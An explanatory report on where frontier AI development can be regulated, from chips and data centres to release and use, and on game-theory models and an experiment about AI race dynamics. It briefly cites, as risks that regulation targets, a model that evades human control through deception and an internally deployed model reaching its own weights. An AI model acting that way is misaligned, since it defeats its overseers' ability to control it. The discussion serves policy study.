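# Where frontier AI development can be regulated, and how far the race argument against regulation holds

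## The stages of AI development, the kinds of rule, and the race argument

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a small part of AI policy. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision software. Frontier rules target only models that could do damage on a very large scale. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave as examples a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and a model that evades human control through deception.

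A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Laws usually define it by training compute. "Compute" means both the computing work and the chips that do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. US legislators and their advisers have most often proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

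A government can constrain frontier developers at several stages of AI development, or intervention points. At each one, it faces the objection that whoever accepts a rule falls behind rivals who do not, so companies and governments will refuse the rule, evade it or drop it. The strength of this objection, called the race argument, depends partly on the stage at which the rule applies.

### From chip to customer

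A frontier model starts with chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design the processors, and foundries manufacture them using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing at about 90%. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of chips it designed itself. A rule aimed at the foundries would probably cover those chips, which a rule aimed at Nvidia would miss. Outsiders can observe much of this stage, since officials can count chips and check whether a shipment crossed a border.

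The chips go into data centres. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Owners often rent their compute to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a legal duty on those providers reaches two of the leading developers. Cloud companies already meter their customers' use for billing, and they can cut a customer off immediately.

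A large data centre is hard to hide. It can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits and a great deal of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts worldwide in 2023. The paper adds that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what the machines in it are doing. Outsiders still have to guess at a lab's computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick), because nobody outside Google knows how the company splits its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and other uses.

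Training turns compute into a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in text from a large part of the internet. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten US firms at the frontier. An outsider might notice a training run's electricity use but could not easily tell the run from other computing work. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half to serve customers, and that in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even the developer may not know what a model can do during training, which is when Ball and Ramakrishnan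 say its capabilities are hardest to judge.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model inside the company, often before any release. The same few firms are involved. Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be worse at this stage than after release, because a model inside the company can more easily access private code and its own weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Outsiders see almost nothing unless the developer gives them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

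A developer can release a model in very different ways. It can offer the model as a chatbot or through an API, which lets other companies' software send the model requests. In both cases the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can change or withdraw the model. The developer can instead publish the weights, after which anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Any researcher can test a released model's behaviour, which makes release much easier to observe than the two stages before it.

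Many more actors are involved at the stage of use than at earlier stages. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. Businesses build models into their own products, and they know things about context that no chip maker could, such as whether a text is satire or fraud. But a single copy of a model needs little compute to run, and no regulator can find every copy.

### The kinds of rule

Seven kinds of rule recur at these stages.

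- An access control limits who may obtain an input or a model. US export controls on advanced chips are the main example; a duty on cloud providers to check who their customers are is another.
- A reporting threshold obliges a company to inform the government when some quantity passes a line. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this for very large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
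- A licence is permission that a company must obtain before an activity starts.
- An evaluation before release is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.
- An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's controls and claims are as stated.
- A disclosure rule makes the developer publish, or hand to an agency, such things as its safety plans and its reports of serious incidents.
- Liability makes the developer pay for harm after the harm has happened.

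*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring a licence at three stages of AI development, which are training, the release of weights and access through an API. It borrows from US aviation law, under which the regulator approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. The parallel is loose because a model, unlike an aircraft, can be copied by transferring a file. Most of the control therefore has to come before the weights leave the developer's systems.

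Licences and tests before release try to prevent harm, incident reports respond to it, and liability does some of both. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is worth more when harm is fast or irreversible. But prevention requires predicting the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a wrong prediction produces an overbroad rule. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules before, at and after release, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread.

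The kinds of rule also differ in how much time they take. A disclosure duty takes a developer some staff hours. A licensing requirement can hold up a training run for as long as the regulator needs to decide, and the race argument is about this kind of delay.

### What makes an intervention point usable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a good point to regulate. It is detectable, because frontier work takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip doing one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain has very few firms.

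No other ingredient rates as well. The same authors rate data and algorithms as hard to detect, and talent as hard to measure. Algorithms are also nearly impossible to keep from people once they are published. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A finished model is also hard to detect, which is the main reason the authors give for acting early. Rules on deployment alone would miss stolen or shared copies, and some models could do harm far beyond the place where they run.

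The main argument against intervening early, made by Curl and Rozenshtein, is that earlier interventions are blunter. The same chip can serve medical research or weapons development, and a rule on chips cannot distinguish between them. It also affects many people who have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. A shortage of chips also pushes companies to learn to do more with fewer, and Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficient models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek may be an unintended result of export controls. If that continues, compute will become a worse guide to capability as governments rely on it more.

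These two positions are more compatible than they look. Regulators can use compute to find frontier work and stop it, but compute is very weak evidence of whether the work is dangerous. To learn that, someone has to examine the model or the company.

Regulating at a given point in AI development also requires someone who can enforce the rule. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalty is enough to deter. On penalties, they draw on the finding in criminology that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

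### Models, uses or companies

Choosing a stage to regulate doesn't settle whom the rule should cover. Advocates of rules on models want to regulate the technology itself, so that a few developers carry the burden and everyone else can use AI freely. Advocates of rules on uses would let developers experiment and would regulate what people do with the result, for instance in lending or hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think neither kind of rule should be the main one, and propose rules on companies. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

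Their case against rules on models is mostly a case against using training compute as the trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to "think" during use. Part of its ability therefore came from compute that a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that same month. As compute gets cheaper, thresholds also come to cover models nowhere near the frontier. Defining what counts as training compute is difficult as well. The trigger could instead be dangerous properties themselves, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

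Rules on uses do no better in their account, because a tendency to deceive arises in training and a customer can neither detect it nor fix it. Such rules can also be more burdensome than they appear. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs, credit and other services. Read literally, the bill might have required an assessment from a firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement.

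So they propose regulating the firm, as the law does with banks, where safety depends on how the institution runs from day to day. The rules might apply, for example, to firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Such rules could address dangers that no rule on a single model would cover, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret, sabotage by an employee, or the internal use of several models in combination.

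This approach misses a firm that builds something dangerous for less than a billion dollars, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect that cheaper methods may drive future progress. They leave room for other triggers alongside theirs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several, including training cost, results on tests of dangerous skills and the number of commercial users, and would have lawmakers choose among them according to the law's purpose. A statute can also combine the approaches, using company size to determine which firms are covered and the model's properties to determine what those firms must do.

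### The race argument

Who the rivals are varies, and the argument takes three forms accordingly.

Curl and Rozenshtein describe a race to the bottom between companies, in which competition pushes developers to cut safety work that brings them no commercial advantage. Jurisdictions risk losing business, because developers who face heavy duties in one country may rent their compute in another. A government that foresees this may decide not to legislate. The race between states is over military and political power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

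In practice these forms overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that races in its exercises were sometimes between companies, sometimes between states, and sometimes between companies backed by states. Companies also use the states' version of the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI has opposed particular US rules by arguing that they would put the country at a disadvantage against China.

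Whichever form it takes, the argument needs more than the existence of rivals. It rests on five premises:

1. Slowing down costs position.
2. Rivals will not slow down too.
3. Coming second costs more than the danger that speed adds.
4. Nobody can see cheating in time to respond.
5. Nobody can bind all the rivals that matter.

This division is for convenience, and no single author uses it. It is closest to the list in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as the best humans in every cognitive field) but set out what its supporters assume: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Those assumptions bear on whether a state should race. This report adds premises 4 and 5 because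 the question for regulation is whether a rule would hold.

The race argument does not apply to a rule that imposes little burden, because premise 1 is false of that rule. Premise 5 distinguishes unilateral restraint, where one party slows and its rivals do not have to, from a common rule that binds all competitors. A legislature can impose a common rule on companies within its country, and then it no longer matters whether they would have slowed voluntarily, though the problem can return if they have a rival abroad. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so the argument between them depends almost entirely on premise 4. Each side might keep an agreement if it could detect the other's violations early enough.

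Premise 3 might fail even if rivals will not slow, nobody can bind them and cheating can't be detected. If speed is dangerous enough, a party might still do better by holding back. A simple game theory model makes this precise.

### Two developers and a prize

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it may not be good for anyone.

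Suppose two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each must decide whether to race or hold back. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. The chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 5% if neither races and higher if one or both do. The numbers are invented, and the example is useful for showing what happens when they change.

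A developer's expected payoff is the value of the prize, times its chance of winning, times the chance that no disaster occurs. In this example, the prize is worth 100, and the chance of disaster is 5% if neither developer races, 20% if one does and 35% if both do. If neither races, each expects 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5. If only one races, it expects 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 and its rival expects 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16. If both race, each expects 100 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5.

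If its rival holds back, a developer gets 64 by racing and 47.5 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 32.5 by racing and 16 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and each gets 32.5, though each would have got 47.5 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of an AGI race a view of the race with the same structure, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back while the other side races.

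If the danger rises to 50% with one racer and 60% with two, racing alone yields only 40, less than the 47.5 from mutual restraint. A developer that expects its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it will race, because it gets 20 by racing and only 10 by staying behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others. The obstacle to restraint is now mistrust, so credible reassurance would be enough to keep both sides restrained, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each side would break a promise that nobody enforced.

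With 50% and 95%, mutual racing pays 2.5. Even a developer whose rival is racing does better to stay behind and take its 10.

| Chance of disaster (one racer / two racers) | Both hold back | One races (racer / rival) | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 35% | 47.5 each | 64 / 16 | 32.5 each | Both race |
| 50% / 60% | 47.5 each | 40 / 10 | 20 each | Both hold back, or both race |
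| 50% / 95% | 47.5 each | 40 / 10 | 2.5 each | Both hold back |

All three rows have the same prize and the same 80% for a lone racer, and they differ only in the danger. Knowing that two parties are rivals is therefore not enough to tell which game they are playing. In the set-up of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual caution likewise beats mutual racing only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

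The risks in the lower rows are very high. With these payoffs, restraint becomes a sensible response to a rival's restraint only when a lone racer brings a chance of disaster above about 41%, and few people would put the real figure that high. But the example also treats disaster as rather mild, since it only wipes out the prize. Suppose the risks are 20% and 35% again, but a disaster also causes each developer a further loss. Racing adds 16.5 to the expected prize and 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whatever the rival does. Once the further loss exceeds 16.5 ÷ 0.15 = 110, slightly more than the prize itself, racing is no longer worthwhile and the prisoner's dilemma disappears, even though the odds of disaster are unchanged.

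This may be why the argument fits companies better than states. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake unless the disaster reaches them personally, so a company may treat any further loss as close to zero. A government could lose its whole population. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. The key variable is the harm from losing control. Both states pause if that harm is high enough and race if it is low. At intermediate levels, the model produces either a game of trust like the stag hunt or a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking. The latter cannot occur between two equal developers.

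They add that states act on the cost they perceive, not the true cost. Rivals can perceive different costs, which makes restraint less likely. Suppose one developer believes the figures in the top row of the table and the other believes those in the middle row. The first developer, who is more optimistic, races whatever the other does. The second knows this and races too, because it gets 20 by racing and only 10 by holding back.

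## When rivals race and when they hold back: two models and an experiment

In the two-developer game, each developer could only race or hold back, and each outcome had a given chance of disaster. Real developers also decide how much safety to give up, and they can change course when they see what a rival is doing. Two models cover these decisions. One quantifies premise 3, how much a developer loses by coming second. The other shows how much depends on premise 4, whether anyone can see cheating in time.

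### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The three wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later models of AI races often start from it.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

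A team gets 1 if it wins and nothing goes wrong, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A higher maximum μ means that skill matters more compared with recklessness. If μ is 5, the most skilled team may be several points ahead, while a rival gains only one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with full precautions.

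Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.01/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, they choose full safety.

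With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both be fully safe, while five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Each extra team makes every other team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's, which would give it s − Δ, while accepting defeat would give it (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, above which the runner-up would do better by trying to win. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and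 the chance of disaster is 70%.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% |
| Their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams and more information each make the race more dangerous here. More information increases the danger because a team that learns the race is close has a reason to cut corners.

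In some cases, however, adding teams lowers the risk. If enmity is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in this situation, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Publishing everyone's capability can also be safer than leaving each team to know only its own, if both μ and enmity are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, it reduces the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but no regulator could bring that about.

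Enmity is easier to influence. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to include a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose developers with an enmity of 1 pledge half of the prize to causes they care about somewhat, so that they consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety level from 0.30 to 0.48. The pledge could take effect only once every competitor had signed, so nobody would lose ground by signing early. But a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

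All these teams choose their safety level once, so no team can see a rival cut corners and respond, or promise to stay careful for as long as the others do. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they could have modelled a process over time. Because they did not, their finding about information has limited implications for regulation. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are, but not what those rivals are doing. An audit or a treaty inspection would show what rivals are doing, but that information is useful only to someone who can still react.

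### Choosing a speed from moment to moment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can react to each other. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. They were writing in September 2026, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster cannot strike while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. The hazard stays the same or grows as the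 leader gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger immediately, because the models that already exist remain dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of exp(αA − βB). The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. When the two advance together, both profits grow at rate α − β. The firms discount future profit at a rate r, which must exceed α − β or the firms would be infinitely valuable.

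In the simplest comparison, both firms start exactly on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant, λ. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate x and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − x), and a hazard has the same effect as raising r.

If both firms pace, meaning that they advance at speed g along the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Each firm is worth

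1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow at α − β under a hazard of λ, and each is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the other, and r cancels out. The condition is

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With time measured in years, if g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, it equals 0.02 a year. The firms then give up half of their 4% annual growth, which is worthwhile if racing carries a hazard of at least 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of disaster reaches 50% within 35 years.

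The 4% is only an example, and it is low for a booming industry. If joint racing raised profits at a rate of 20% a year, the hazard would have to reach 10% a year before the firms preferred to pace.

### What the firms want and what they get

The condition just derived shows which outcome both firms prefer. To find out whether they will reach it, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, not on their past actions. They examine two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides when to slow down for it, and once they are level on the threshold they advance along it together.

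With a constant hazard, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium of this kind do two firms that start level on the threshold pace forever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for preferring to pace. The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival will not slow down. If a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races, the hazard is zero while the leader paces, because neither firm is above the threshold. For each unit of capability it forgoes, the leader loses α in profit growth and gets nothing back from its rival. It will therefore pace for a while only if the hazard it avoids is greater than (1 − g)α. When both firms pace, each gets β back from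 the other's restraint, so it loses only α − β.

Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and g is still 0.5. The two firms then jointly prefer to pace from 2% a year upwards, but racing remains an equilibrium up to 5%. If α rises to 0.30 and β to 0.26, the firms take far more business from each other. The difference between α and β is still 0.04, so they still prefer to pace from 2% upwards, but racing now remains an equilibrium up to 15%. Fiercer rivalry therefore makes the firms more likely to race when both would prefer to pace.

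Between the cutoffs, the game is a stag hunt, and the heads of two leading laboratories have described their position in roughly these terms. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

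Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer to race, because a disaster would cost them only their own future profits. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and helping them trust each other would achieve nothing. A government that wanted them to slow down would have to overrule both. A company in this position that says it would slow down if its rivals did is either mistaken or insincere.

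The result for low hazards is more limited when firms remember the past, because they can then make threats and promises that depend on it, which allows more outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing forever is still the only outcome below the lower cutoff if these firms are impatient enough, but they do not rule out other arrangements between more patient firms. With α at 0.10 and β at 0.06, "impatient enough" means that the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than 34% a year.

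### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example with α = 0.10, the cutoffs fall from 2% to 1% and from 5% to 2.5%, because firms that pace now give up only a quarter of their possible speed. When the hazard depends on the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is at least as strong as the second, as long as the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate with distance. But even very fast safety progress may not end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

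A higher hazard also favours pacing. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the varying hazard.

A firm's patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant, as the algebra showed. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further from safety, the worst danger comes late in the race. Patient firms give that later danger more weight, so they are more willing to hold back, while a company that badly needs revenue this year will tend to discount it.

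So far the firms have started on the threshold, but they may already be above it. Holding back then means pausing and living with the hazard until safety catches up. With a discount rate of 10%, α − β at 0.04, g at 0.5 and a hazard of 3%, a pause is worthwhile for two level firms only if it will take less than about 2.6 years. At a hazard of 5%, they would accept a pause of up to 5.9 years. If safety is further behind than that, both prefer to keep racing. If frontier models are already far ahead of the methods for controlling them, firms like these can be expected to show little voluntary restraint.

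The model leaves out developers' choice of how careful to be, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as central. The safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they cannot spend money on safety research instead of slowing down. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard, which nobody has measured for real AI development. It includes only two firms, although a calibrated model by Gan covers several developers.

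### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. To allow for internal deployment, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and releasing it. The rival sees the capability only when it is released.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L before noticing. By then the cheat has gained a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close because it can only match the cheat's speed. With g = 0.5 and a lag of a year, the lead equals half a year of full-speed work. The cheat earns higher profits from this lead until disaster strikes. A longer lag increases the reward for cheating, and beyond some length the threat of a race no longer deters cheating.

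With α = 0.10, β = 0.06, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, their formulas give the following limits.

| Hazard per year | Equilibrium if firms see everything at once | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing | None |
| 2.5% | Racing or pacing | 2.2 years |
| 3% | Racing or pacing | 4.8 years |
| 4% | Racing or pacing | 12.5 years |
| 6% | Pacing | Any |

These limits look long next to the months that usually pass between a model's completion and its release, but they depend heavily on the rivalry between the firms. At a hazard of 3%, raising α and β to 0.30 and 0.26 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 4.8 years to about 11 months. Both firms still prefer pacing to racing, but if the lag is longer than that, each would break the agreement anyway, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

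A lag also weakens the result for high hazards, because racing by both firms is then an equilibrium outcome at every level of hazard, including 6%. If your rival is level with you and racing, slowing down doesn't make you safer, since the hazard depends only on whoever is in front. But Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part.

Their remedy is to let outsiders observe companies' internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR work inside a developer and report on it. This would shorten or remove the lag, and a firm could gain from agreeing to it, since its openness reassures its rival. Audits and disclosure rules can therefore do more than catch unsafe practices. A rule that reveals what companies are doing without limiting it can make restraint stable between companies that already prefer it, though it would not help at all below the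 lower cutoff.

The model probably understates the case for inspecting companies' internal work, because it treats an AI system as harmless until the company releases it. If Sastry and colleagues are right about the dangers of internal deployment, a secret race endangers everyone before any rival can detect it.

The two economists' earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, neither firm has much reason to stop first, and in some equilibria both continue until disaster is certain. If the delay is usually short, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second.

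Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust by having each firm suspect that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while if it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and better monitoring can make the outcome worse before it improves it. A firm that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast monitoring solves this problem because the rival then responds almost immediately. A half-measure such as an annual report might therefore do less good than its supporters expect or the simpler model implies.

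### People playing the race

The models assume that firms calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and paired those who passed a comprehension test. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

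Each player represented a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point per round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

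At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. Losers kept their small earnings and faced no setback, however often they had been unsafe.

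The two researchers registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose unsafe development 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in this group, at 64.0%. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once they controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups were not well matched. In the 10% group, 67 of the 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of the 105 in the 60% group.

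The design may explain why even a 90% maximum risk did not deter people, since that risk applies only to a player who is unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race at that level, two players who are always safe each get 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, or 59 in total. If one player is unsafe just once while the other stays safe, that player wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an expected total of about 99.

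The study's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one of the main regressions, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later, though this result was weaker.

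The evidence on falling behind is less solid than the title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development after a round in which both had been safe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It disappeared when the researchers left out the first-round choice, and the simpler regressions estimated a small effect in the opposite direction. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, neither falling behind nor the opponent's last move was significant at the usual 5% level, though both came close. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these associations do not show causation.

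A player who is behind may also take risks for reasons other than fear of losing. The setback hits only winners, so a player who is likely to lose earns more in every round by being reckless and runs little risk of the setback. A company that is behind in AI would not be spared a disaster that affects everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to risk and to their opponents. Some recalled the rules correctly but still lost track of the race, and describing the game differently could change the models' choices. Language models are therefore not yet a substitute for human players.

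### Private risk and common danger

In the experiment, each player risked only their own earnings. The game's design is based on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of AI races where the risk also falls only on the developer who takes it. The paper leaves effects on everyone else to a supplement. Confining the risk to the developer fits some AI failures, such as a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation, but not the disasters in the two theoretical models, which leave everyone with nothing.

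A danger common to all players can strengthen or weaken their incentives to be careful. It gives each player a reason to want the other to be careful, which makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the experiment, an opponent's recklessness could cost a player the prize but could not destroy the player's own company. But a company that endangers the public bears only part of the risk, while someone who takes a private risk bears all of it. Being careful also does little to protect a company from a shared danger if the rival in the lead is careless.

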